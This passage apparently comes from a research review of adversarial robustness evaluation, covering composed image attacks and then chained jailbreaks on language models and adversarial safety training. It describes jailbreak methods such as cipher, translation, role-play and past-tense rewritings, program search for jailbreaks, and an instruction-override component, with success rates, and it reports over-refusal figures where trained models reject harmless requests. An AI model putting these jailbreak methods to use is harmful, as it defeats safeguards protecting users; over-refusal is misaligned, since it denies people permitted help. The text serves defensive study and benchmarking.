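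This is to some extent normal for robustness benchmarks, and most leading entries on RobustBench also train on the exact type and size of noise in the test. CARBEN lacks competing entries trained on the same attacks, though the published code and weights make these possible. In 2025, 刘 and colleagues trained on the same six components and scored slightly higher than GAT-fs in their own test. The choice of ranges is harder to defend, because the full-circle hue range rewards classifiers that ignore colour, even for tasks that depend on it.

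Dai and colleagues object that CARBEN's semantic components are too weak compared with ReColor and StAdv, which optimise the change at every pixel. They therefore consider it unclear how well CARBEN reflects robustness to multiple attacks. Hsiung and colleagues chose the simpler changes partly for realism. For example, a camera's aperture can change a picture's brightness, and a lens filter can change its hue and saturation.

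Even these simple changes, together with noise, reduce the accuracy of every classifier in the table trained without GAT to below 4%, so the test is strong enough to show that those classifiers aren't robust. The objection is stronger against GAT's own scores. Adding ReColor or StAdv to the list could only lower the true figure of about 22%, and nobody has measured by how much.

Another problem is that CAA uses ordinary PGD for its noise, which favours some classifiers over others. In the noise-only tests by Hsiung and colleagues, replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowers accuracy by about 3 points for AWP, TRADES and FAT, 4 to 5 for the GAT classifiers, and 11 and 13 for the two PAT classifiers. It also reverses the order of the two PAT classifiers. A stronger search inside CAA could therefore change close rankings, but it would remove GAT's 15-point lead only if it lowered GAT's accuracy far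 more than that of the others.

Fixing this need not take much computation, because the stronger search has to run only on pictures that the model still classifies correctly after CAA. In the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 pictures, that is about 2,180 for the GAT-fs ResNet-50 and 370 for the L-infinity-trained one. The tester could keep the semantic changes that CAA found and run AutoAttack's noise search on the altered pictures.

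CARBEN also has no held-out components, so a developer can train on everything in the test. This can matter a lot, as the defences tested in MultiRobustBench failed under attacks they had not been trained on. RobustBench's noise tracks have no hidden attack type either, but a public test of a stated threat model is still useful if readers don't treat it as a test of general robustness.

A leave-one-out test would measure how well GAT handles a component left out of training. It would train six classifiers with GAT-f, leaving out a different component each time, and test each classifier on all six components. At the speeds Hsiung and colleagues report for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, this would take roughly 640 GPU-hours, about a seventh of what they used for one ImageNet classifier. Rotation would be informative to leave out because it moves pixels, while the other four semantic components only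 recolour them.

### Measuring the gap to the worst case

A classifier's score under one attack doesn't show how much further a better attack could lower it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) address this problem for pixel noise in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They also object to testing at a single noise limit, since one classifier can score higher than another at 8/255 but lower at 12/255.

The method uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. If the smallest change found for a picture has size 6/255, the picture counts as robust at every size limit below 6/255 and as broken at 6/255 and above. One run over the test set therefore gives a curve of robust accuracy against the size limit. The method runs many such attacks and keeps the smallest successful change for each picture. The resulting curve is the attack frontier, the lowest robust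 accuracy that the pool of attacks achieves at each limit.

They then score a single attack, or a cheaper selection from the pool, by how close it comes to the frontier. In simplified notation, the attack optimality index is

$$\text{AOI} = \frac{R - A}{R - A^*},$$

where $A$ is the area under the attack's own curve, $A^*$ is the area under the frontier, and $R$ is the area if no attack ever succeeded. With $R = 10$, $A^* = 4$ and $A = 4.3$, the index is 5.7/6, or 95%. An attack on the frontier scores 100%.

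Scionis and colleagues used 17 classifiers to decide how to divide a fixed number of model queries among the attacks. At each step, their program makes the change that gains the most optimality per extra query. They then tested the selections on 13 other CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, with 1,000 pictures for each. With 12,000 queries per picture, the selections matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 classifiers for L1 noise, 12 for L2 noise and 10 for L-infinity noise.

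AutoAttack also did well. For L-infinity noise, its index was between 98.3% and 99.7% on those 13 classifiers, so the standard scores are probably close to what the best known attacks would give. For L2 noise, the index fell as low as 93.7%. The frontier is only as strong as the attacks in its pool, and a new kind of attack could lower it. The index therefore measures the distance to the best known attacks, which may miss the true worst case.

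The choice of limit affected rankings more. When the researchers varied the L2 limit, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places. They propose ranking defences by the area under the whole curve instead. They divide this area by that of an imaginary defence that is as robust on each image as the best classifier in the comparison is on that image.

CARBEN has the same weakness as other single-limit tests, because it fixes one range for each component. A composed attack has no single size to minimise, but a tester could scale all six ranges by a common factor. At a factor of 0.5, the attacker could rotate a picture by up to 5 degrees, shift its hue by up to 90 degrees and add noise of up to 4/255. Every sequence allowed at a small factor is also allowed at a larger one, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the factor grows. Plotting accuracy against the factor would give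 a curve like those of Scionis and colleagues, although it would still depend on the relative sizes chosen for the six ranges.

A frontier for composed attacks would be more useful than one for noise, because searches such as Comp-PGD and joint tuning differ so much in strength. Running several searches and counting an image as misclassified if any succeeds would give a tighter bound than CARBEN's single search. It would also show whether GAT's scores are as close to the worst case as those of the other classifiers.

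### Other evaluation work from 2026

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents open-source testing software with more than 50 attacks, including several kinds of noise and both semantic and spatial changes. It reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness across kinds of noise for strong CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench. This supports MultiRobustBench's finding that averages hide serious weaknesses.

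Talluri also reviews nine works on robustness testing and ranks worst-case robustness to multiple attacks as the most important of five open problems. The ranking is one researcher's judgement, based on scores he assigned himself. He attributes the gap partly to the amount of testing required, which grows with the number of attack types times the number of strengths. That formula covers attacks applied one at a time, and the number of tests grows much faster when the order of attacks matters.

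Of the image-classifier benchmarks discussed here, only CARBEN scores composed attacks whose strengths and order come from a search. RobustBench's noise tracks and *Adversarial Frontiers* test one kind of noise at a time, and MultiRobustBench and AUTO-ART take the average or worst case over separate attacks. LIBERO-Pro2.0 also combines changes, but it tests robot-control models and fixes the combinations in advance.

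## Experiments with chained jailbreaks on language models

A chained jailbreak is a composed attack on a language model in which the attacker rewrites a harmful request, for example by translating it, and then applies another rewriting to the result. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the components "primitives" and their combinations "composites". Most of the controlled experiments used models that are now old or very small, so the results are better evidence of how rewritings interact than of how safe current models are.

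### What changes when the input is text

Image attacks have limits that a computer can check, such as a rotation of at most 10 degrees or a change of at most 8/255 per pixel, but prompt rewritings have no shared measure of size. Although a cipher can replace more or fewer letters, nobody can say how many replaced letters equal a translation. Experimenters therefore limit which rewritings the attacker may use, and most also require the model's response to answer the original request.

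A later rewriting can also erase an earlier one. If a paraphrase follows a cipher, the final prompt may no longer contain both changes, in which case the chain is effectively a single rewriting.

By the containment argument, an ideal attacker on images never does worse by adding a component, because every component used by Hsiung and colleagues has a neutral strength that leaves the image unchanged. The argument does not carry over directly to translating a request, which has no neutral strength. An attacker who must apply rewriting $M_1$ and then $M_2$ to a request $p$ sends $M_2(M_1(p))$, which may succeed less often than $M_1(p)$ or $M_2(p)$. The containment argument applies only if the attacker may skip a rewriting, because the options then include each rewriting on its own.

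*Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) avoids erasure by using only reversible transformations of the text. Each of its 20 transformations $f$ has an inverse, so $f^{-1}(f(s)) = s$ apart from details such as capital letters. Applying the inverses in the opposite order undoes a chain, so the request is always recoverable, although the model may fail to decode it.

Huang drew 25 random chains of transformations for each of 320 harmful requests and counted a request as answered if at least one chain worked. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 83.8% to 91.2% on five models from 2024. A single random chain per request had a low ASR. Trying the 20 transformations separately did about as well as 25 chains, so the number of attempts seems to have mattered more than the chaining.

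### Searching for chains with h4rm3l

Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *H4RM3L*, introduced a formal language of the same name in which a jailbreak is a short program. The program composes primitives, which are Python functions that take a text and return a changed one. If $p(x)$ is the request $x$ after program $p$ has rewritten it, the program's success rate is

$$\text{ASR}(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{I}}\; H(x,\, LM(p(x))),$$

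where $\mathcal{I}$ is a distribution of harmful requests, $LM$ gives the target model's response, and $H$ is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise.

The language can express any transformation of text, so the search can't go through all programs. It keeps a pool of examples, which starts with published jailbreaks, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose 15 programs from the pool.
2. Show them to a second language model, which writes 20 new ones.
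3. Test each valid new program on five harmful requests.
4. Add the programs that score above the pool's average.

The choice in the first step is a bandit problem, like the choice of attacks in CAS. The rule that worked best draws each program's priority from a Beta distribution with parameters $\lambda t s$ and $\lambda t(1-s)$, where $s$ is the program's measured success rate, $t$ is the round number and $\lambda$ is a constant. The average priority is $s$, and the spread shrinks over time. For a program with $s = 0.6$, the standard deviation is 0.20 when $\lambda t = 5$ and 0.06 when $\lambda t = 60$. Early rounds therefore sometimes build on weak programs, while later rounds mostly build on strong ones.

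Against GPT-4o, the 20 best programs averaged a success rate above 80% within ten rounds. These scores are very noisy because each is based on only five requests. A program that works half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of a perfect score, and picking the top scorers favours such lucky results.

Doumbouya and colleagues then built a benchmark of 83 attacks: the unchanged request, 22 published jailbreaks, and the ten best programs found for each of six models. They tested each attack on 50 requests. The highest ASR on each model ranged from 44% to 94%, and the best new program beat the best published jailbreak by 10 to 50 percentage points. These scores are now out of date because newer models have replaced all six. They were not fully comparable even in 2024, because Anthropic noticed the experiments and added safety filters to the researchers' account before the final tests of its two models.

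Across 10,460 of the programs, the attack success rate (ASR) generally rose with the number of primitives. This is weak evidence that longer chains work better, because the search kept building on what had already succeeded. A fair test would compare random chains of each length. Programs with a high ASR on one model usually did worse on the others, although the best programs for each target model also worked well on the two OpenAI models.

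### All ordered pairs of 12 rewritings

In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choio and colleagues (2026) tested chains without selecting them for success. They implemented 12 simple rewritings, including translation, paraphrasing, a cipher, role-play and the insertion of stray symbols. They applied all 132 ordered pairs of different rewritings to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. This gave 68,640 chained prompts for each of three models: DeepSeek-chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. They chose these models over newer ones because stronger safeguards might have blocked every weak rewriting and left no interactions to measure.

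A language model carried out each rewriting under fixed instructions, so the same rewriting could produce different text on each run. Used alone, eleven of the twelve rewritings had attack success rates between 0% and 24.4%, depending on the model, while the other reached 46.6% to 69.9%.

Bugnot and colleagues judged pairs by two criteria. **Completeness** requires both changes to survive in the finished prompt:

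$$\text{Complete}(p'') = \text{pers}_1(p'') \wedge \text{pers}_2(p''), \qquad p'' = M_2(M_1(p)),$$

where $\text{pers}_i$ is true if the prompt still shows the effect of rewriting $i$. Language models made these decisions, and they agreed with human labels in about 92% of cases on 266 test prompts.

**Validity** requires the pair to beat each part alone on the target model $T$:

$$\text{ASR}_T(M_1 \text{ then } M_2) > \max\left(\text{ASR}_T(M_1),\, \text{ASR}_T(M_2)\right).$$

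If two rewritings succeed 10% and 15% of the time on their own, and the pair succeeds 12% of the time, the pair is better than the weaker one alone but isn't valid. An answer counts as a success only if one classifier finds it unsafe and another finds that it fulfils the original request.

For each model, Bugnot and colleagues set aside pairs whose number of complete prompts was below the median, and checked the rest for validity:

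| Outcome | Share of the 132 pairs |
|---|---|
| Both changes survive often enough, and the pair beats both parts | 5–14% |
| Both changes survive often enough, but the pair doesn't beat both parts | about 36–45% |
| Too few prompts show both changes | about half |

The two changes in a pair reinforced each other in about 7 to 18 pairs, depending on the model. Bugnot and colleagues don't divide the middle group into pairs that interfered and pairs that made no difference. A cut at the median always removes about half the pairs, so the "half" in the last row isn't a finding. The median itself is more informative. On DeepSeek-chat it was 134 of 520 prompts, so in a typical pair both changes survived on only about a quarter of the prompts.

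Some pairs of methods clearly interfered with each other. One group combined an instruction to ignore earlier instructions with translation, a cipher, paraphrasing or inserted symbols. Both changes survived in an average of 338 prompts, but the average ASR was only 0.76%, compared with 5.1% over the three models when the other four methods were used alone. Adding the instruction, which was nearly useless by itself, therefore made the attack weaker.

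Order mattered more than it usually does for images. When symbol insertion came first, most pairs had no complete prompts, because the next rewriting removed the symbols or couldn't work with the damaged text. The strongest rewriting generally worked better second than first. When it followed a weak attack, the pair's ASR was well above that of the weak attack alone, but still below that of the strong rewriting alone.

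Few gains carried over between models. Bugnot and colleagues report that no pair improved the ASR on all three models. Of the 11 pairs that begin with one particular rewriting, their table marks seven as gains on GPT-3.5 Turbo, two on DeepSeek-chat and one on GPT-4 Turbo. The table also marks one pair as a gain on all three models, which contradicts their statement unless the table compares pairs with only their first part. If it does, it overstates how often the two parts reinforced each other.

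The share of 5–14% could be too high or too low. The ASR of a pair covers only the prompts in which both changes survived, whereas the single rewritings were scored on all 520. If the changes survive more often in requests that are easy to jailbreak, a pair can have a higher ASR than its parts even if the changes do not interact. Some gains may also be due to chance, because any gain above zero counts as valid and an ASR of 10% measured on 134 prompts has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. But setting aside half the pairs may have hidden some real gains. Comparing each pair with its parts on the same prompts, with repeated runs, would remove most of this uncertainty.

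Completeness also matters when training on combined jailbreaks, because a prompt that has lost one of its two changes does not train the model on the combination.

### The best configuration and the union

A pair can fail the validity test and still give the attacker something new. Suppose an attacker has two rewritings, A and B, and tries three requests:

| Configuration | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | ASR |
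|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | answered | answered | refused | 67% |
| B | refused | answered | refused | 33% |
| A then B | refused | refused | answered | 33% |
| Any of the three | answered | answered | answered | 100% |

The chain has half the ASR of A, so it isn't valid, but it is the only configuration that gets the third request answered. An attacker who can try all three configurations gets every request answered, while the best configuration alone has an ASR of 67%. Bugnot and colleagues report an ASR for each pair but not the share of requests that at least one configuration gets answered, so their results don't show how many more requests an attacker could get answered by adding the 132 pairs to the 12 single rewritings.

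Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that jailbreak papers should always report the union. They call it Union Coverage, the share of requests that at least one tested configuration gets answered. Image researchers already count this way in AutoAttack. Maple and colleagues also propose the Variant Sensitivity Measure,

$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}},$$

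which is 0 if all configurations work equally well and close to 1 if one is far better than the rest. In the three-request example, the mean is 44% and the VSM is 0.33.

The experiments used 100 harmful requests and two existing attacks, PAIR and bijection learning. In PAIR, a second language model revises the prompt after each refusal. Its nine configurations combined three sets of instructions with one, two or three rounds. Bijection learning uses examples to teach the target a made-up letter code. Its 36 configurations varied how many letters the code changed and how many examples the target received.

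| Attack | Target model | Best | Mean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The union exceeds the best single configuration by 18 to 33 points. The PAIR unions cover only the three configurations with three rounds, so the full unions could be higher.

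Maple and colleagues accept the best ASR as the right summary of a single configuration, but point out that real attackers can switch configurations, so it can understate what an attacker can achieve. Researchers can compute the union without new experiments if they have kept the results for each request.

The case for the VSM is weaker because the measure depends heavily on which configurations the researcher includes. On Qwen3-0.6B, 24 of the 36 bijection configurations never worked. Leaving them out would cut the VSM from 0.86 to 0.59 without changing what an attacker could do.

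Some of the gap between the bijection union and the best single configuration may come from asking more often. Bijection is one of the few text components with a neutral strength, and six of its configurations used a code that left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was in plain text. On all three models, the best configuration was one of these six. On Qwen3-0.6B, the six differed only in the number of examples, yet their union was 83%, compared with 52% for the best of them. Nearly all of the 33-point gap on that model therefore appeared without any encoding.

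### Counting attempts

If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much unequal numbers of attempts can distort comparisons of attack success rate (ASR). An earlier paper reported an ASR of 89% for one jailbreak method, which had 392 attempts per request, and 31% for another, which had one scored response. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

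Chouldechova and colleagues also tried 160 unaltered requests on Llama 2 7B, sending each one 50 times with a setting that made the responses highly random. The attack success rate (ASR) was 83%. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about 50 attempts, though with a different judge. A long chain of rewritings could therefore appear powerful while doing little better than repeating the original request.

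In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna-7B by limiting each to at most five responses. Before the change, an attack that repeatedly rephrases the request led a story-based attack by 64% to 32%. Afterward, the story-based attack led by 66% to 16%. The change also reduced the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

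Bugnot and colleagues' comparison is fairer in this respect, because single rewritings and pairs each had one attempt per request. To test whether a union of chains adds anything, an experiment would have to give the single rewritings and the unchanged request as many attempts as the chains.

### How the judge changes the score

An image classifier's answer is either the correct label or not. For a jailbreak, someone has to decide whether the model really helped, and in large experiments that judge is usually a program. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three small models, using 50 requests and three judges. Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier scores how risky a response is. The third judge is the language model Qwen3-30B, which follows the written criteria of an earlier test called StrongREJECT. It rates how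 specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) a response is, each from 1 to 5, and sets $r = 1$ for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. Ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.625, which passes, while two ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5, which doesn't.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
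| Story-based attack | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranks first under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response passes keyword matching because it contains no refusal, but it doesn't help with the request. The model grader is more believable here, though Nguyen and colleagues had not validated it against independent human labels. The same model also wrote the persuasive prompts, so the grader wasn't independent of that attack.

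Even a judge with a fixed overall accuracy can make equally vulnerable models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected score as

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose $\alpha$ is 50% for two models and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. With a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, the first model gets an ASR of 46%. With 90% and 30%, the second gets 60%. The same can happen with two attacks on one model. A chain that often produces garbled or off-topic answers may have a different FPR from its parts, and could seem to reinforce or weaken them only because of the judge.

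Judges do differ this much in practice. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on 596 responses. For every 100 harmful responses, a dedicated classifier caught 97 but also flagged about 19 harmless ones. Three general chat models caught between 6 and 65. Adding harmless framing to a harmful text changed the chat models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases. This is worrying for tests of chained jailbreaks, because many rewritings work by adding such a frame, which the model's answer may keep.

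Taking the union over configurations compounds a judge's false positives. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the union over 36 configurations gives a success rate of 52% even if no response is harmful. Real errors are less regular than this, and many of Maple and colleagues' configurations scored exactly zero. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found in a human audit that judges averaged no better than chance on the unusual responses that attacks produce, and that judge errors explain some of the reported gains from repeated attempts.

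The disagreement is partly about definitions, since *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that different judges define success differently. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes replacing the single verdict with a game of simpler tasks for a language model. This design misses more jailbreaks in exchange for fewer false alarms, which suits unions of attacks, where false alarms accumulate.

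Bugnot and colleagues' safety classifier agreed with human labels on 94% of nearly 10,800 texts, but those texts weren't answers to chained prompts. Several single rewritings scored 0.0% on 520 requests, so the two classifiers together rarely mistook ordinary refusals for successful attacks, though they might still misjudge garbled answers. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack method. With 50 hand-labelled answers per pair of rewritings, that would take 6,600 labels for each model. Checking only the pairs whose rewritings seemed to reinforce each other would take fewer.

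## Training language models on combinations of jailbreaks

GAT trains an image classifier on composed attacks, and developers can similarly train a language model on combined jailbreaks. The model should refuse a harmful request however it is disguised. But it can learn to refuse too broadly and reject harmless requests as well, which researchers call over-refusal. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so evaluations need to measure over-refusal as well as ASR.

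### Jailbreak tactics from real conversations

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, built a large public training set of combined jailbreaks. They took the components, which they call tactics, from prompts that people had already tried on chatbots:

1. They searched two public collections of chatbot conversations and kept about 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model with light safety training.
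2. They read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand.
3. GPT-4 marked the tactics in every prompt and described any new ones, such as presenting the harm as humour.
4. They grouped tactics with similar definitions, which reduced 105,438 examples to 5,688 distinct tactics.

The average prompt contained about six tactics, by GPT-4's count, so ordinary users were already combining them.

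To make a training prompt, Jiang and colleagues drew two to seven tactics at random and had a language model rewrite a harmful request using all of them at once. The tactics therefore have no order, unlike the steps of a composed attack on an image. Two filters removed rewrites that drifted off topic or lost their harmful content. Neither filter checked that every tactic was still present. Tactics can interfere with each other, so some prompts probably combined fewer than intended. Bugnot and colleagues point out that WildTeaming doesn't isolate which tactics reinforce or cancel each other.

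The finished data set, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 prompts with model responses. It contains 50,050 direct harmful requests and 82,728 harmful requests in jailbreak form, all paired with refusals. The rest are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. Of these, 50,050 are direct, such as how to eliminate bacteria from raw sushi, and 78,706 use jailbreak tactics.

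### What training on WildJailbreak changed

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small and now very old model, on 300,000 general examples and 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak examples included 50,000 of each of its four types, and they also trained versions without some of these types. DAN is a separate collection of jailbreak templates written by people, and XSTest contains direct requests that sound harmful but aren't.

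| Safety data added | ASR, WildJailbreak test | ASR, DAN | ASR, direct requests | Harmless jailbreak-form requests refused | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| All four types | 1.7% | 14.0% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Direct requests only | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Jailbreak form only | 2.5% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
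| Harmful requests only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 5.7% | 54.4% | 10.0% |

Training on direct requests generalized poorly to combined jailbreaks, and a model trained only on jailbreaks still answered a fifth of direct harmful requests. WildTeaming always applies at least two tactics, so direct requests need their own training examples.

Without the harmless lookalikes, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests in jailbreak form. It refused only 10% of the XSTest requests, so a developer who tested over-refusal with XSTest alone would have missed most of the problem.

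Removing the lookalikes also raised the ASR on DAN from 14.0% to 36.7%. Without them, the model may have learned to refuse based on a prompt's writing style rather than the content of its request. But if each remaining type kept its 50,000 examples, the model also had half as much safety data, which could explain the increase too.

Adding the full set of safety data had little effect on general ability. The score on one instruction-following test fell from 75.9% to 74.6%, and the score on a conversation test rose from 5.84 to 6.29. In a smaller experiment, 2,000 safety examples helped considerably, but the model needed up to 60,000 to behave correctly more than 95% of the time.

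### Random combinations and the worst combination

In the notation of the compositional objective, WildTeaming's approach amounts to

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(p,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{T\sim Q}\left[L(F_\theta(M(p,T)),\,y)\right],$$

where $p$ is a request, $y$ the desired response, $T$ a random set of tactics drawn from a distribution $Q$, and $M$ the model that rewrites the request. The compositional objective has a maximum over attacks where this has an average over $Q$. If one combination in 10,000 always works and the rest never do, the average error is 0.01% when $Q$ draws them equally often. An attacker who finds that combination succeeds every time.

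$Q$ also stays the same as the model improves, so much of the training goes to combinations the model already refuses. Hsiung and colleagues tried training on images with a fixed set of random semantic changes, which had the same limitation, and it gave less robustness than GAT-f.

Nobody can compute the exact maximum for text. WildTeaming's 5,688 tactics form about 16 million pairs, not counting longer combinations or different wordings. Later methods approximate the maximum by training a second model, or the same model in a second role, to attack the current defender.

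### Attackers that adapt to the model

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model alternates between attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request from WildJailbreak, the defender responds, and a judge scores the result. Half the requests are harmless, and the attacker also scores when the defender refuses one of those. The underlying objective is

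$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_A,\;d\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid a)}\left[r(a,d)\right].$$

Here $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the attacker's and defender's strategies, $a$ is a prompt, $d$ is a response, and $r$ is a reward from −1 to 1 that is negative for unsafe responses. The image objective uses a loss, but $r$ is a reward, so the attacker minimises and the defender maximises.

Liu and colleagues proved that the defender responds safely to every prompt if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The defender can always refuse, which earns a reward of zero, so its reward at equilibrium is at least zero. If the defender's response to any prompt earned a negative reward, the attacker would gain by always sending that prompt, which contradicts the equilibrium. Real training may stop far from equilibrium. The conclusion also holds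 for a model that refuses everything, so the theorem does not rule out over-refusal.

Adapting the attacker helped on some tests. Liu and colleagues compared self-play on Qwen2.5-14B with training against a fixed set of attacks, adding ordinary conversations to both. On WildJailbreak's test set, fixed attacks reduced the ASR from 74.2% to 50.5%, and self-play reduced it to 37.2%. On DAN, the two methods had nearly the same ASR (10.4% and 10.6%). Jiang and colleagues' older model had an ASR of 1.7% on WildJailbreak after training on the tactics used in that test. This suggests that covering the tactics mattered more than adapting the attacker, although the two experiments used different models and training methods.

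Trained attackers tend to repeat whatever works. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, according to GPT-4o, which sorted the attacks into WildTeaming's 35 hand-defined categories. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained separate attackers and defenders with AdvGRPO, and their attackers also narrowed to a few framings, even with two techniques that keep word choice varied. The researchers suggest rewarding attackers for new strategies or adding jailbreaks from outside sources to the defender's training.

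*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) is the method closest to the compositional objective. Its attacker first learns 20 kinds of rewriting from examples, then trains in alternation with a separate defender. During that training, the attacker started to combine rewritings in ways its examples had not shown, such as role-play with translation. It thus searched for combinations of known components that worked on the current defender. Wen and colleagues describe individual cases but don't isolate how much such combinations improved the defender.

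### Over-refusal in adaptive training

Wen and colleagues also trained simpler versions of their defender on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | ASR, WildJailbreak test | Harmless jailbreak-form requests refused | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 0.8% | 6.0% |
| Direct harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 50.4% | 0.4% |
| Fixed attacker | 12.7% | 8.4% | 18.8% |
| Adapting attacker | 19.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% |

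Of the three trained defenders, the one trained against the adapting attacker was the least robust on this test, but it had the best balance because it over-refused less. The version without an attacker again shows that XSTest alone can be misleading, since it refused almost nothing on XSTest but refused half of the harmless requests in jailbreak form.

The two tests can also rank methods in opposite orders. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their AdvGRPO defender with Self-RedTeam and with AdvGame, which trains two models on pairs of better and worse outputs. All three started from Qwen2.5-7B.

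| Method | ASR, WildJailbreak test | ASR, DAN | Harmless jailbreak-form requests refused | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 39.3% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 36.6% | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| AdvGRPO, larger attacker | 21.2% | 24.0% | 11.2% | 6.4% |

AdvGame was the most robust and refused the most XSTest requests, while AdvGRPO refused the most harmless requests phrased as jailbreaks. Small gaps may be noise, since the ASR on WildJailbreak had a standard deviation of 5.4 points when Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated a shorter version of their training three times. Scores from different papers are even harder to compare, because the same untrained model has an ASR of 85.9% in this table and 70.1% in Wen and colleagues' table.

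Over-refusal can be far worse than in either table. Liu and colleagues tested a model after latent adversarial training, which perturbs internal activations instead of prompts. The model answered 0.4% of XSTest's harmless requests, down from 92.4% before the training.

### New combinations of known tactics

WildJailbreak's test set contains 2,000 harmful prompts that Jiang and colleagues made in the same way as the training prompts but held out from training. The model had seen many of the tactics in the test, but most of the combinations were probably new to it because so many are possible. The ASR of 1.7% is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to refuse new combinations of familiar tactics.

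The result is weaker evidence that the trained model learned the tactics themselves. The same kinds of rewriting model wrote the training and test prompts, so the trained model may have recognised their style. The attack success rate (ASR) was eight times as high on DAN, whose prompts come from a different source, but DAN probably shares some tactics with WildJailbreak, so it doesn't test new tactics alone.

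The experiment also lacks a model trained on one tactic per prompt. Without it, we can't tell whether training on combinations improves robustness more than training on the same tactics separately. The same comparison is missing for images. A fair test would train both models on equal numbers of prompts, withhold certain pairs of tactics from both, and test on those pairs.

### New tactics

A language model can fail against a simple rewording that its training missed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, rephrased harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o's ASR rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% with 20 rephrasings per request. The extra attempts explain little of this increase, since 20 independent attempts with a 1% chance of success each would give an ASR of only 18%. Adding past-tense examples to the fine-tuning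 data made GPT-3.5 Turbo resist the tactic, so the failure came from a gap in the training data that was easy to fill once found.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, tested known and outside attacks on the same defender. GPT-4o extracted strategies from ten jailbreak papers, and an attacker model applied them, studied its failures and proposed new ones. The defender, which already had strong safety training, then learned to refuse the prompts that had worked. The researchers ran this cycle twice.

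| Attack | ASR before | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack, one of the ten papers | 68.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The trained attacker's own prompts | 73.0% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Simple Adaptive Attack, not in the ten papers | 100.0% | 96.0% | 38.0% |

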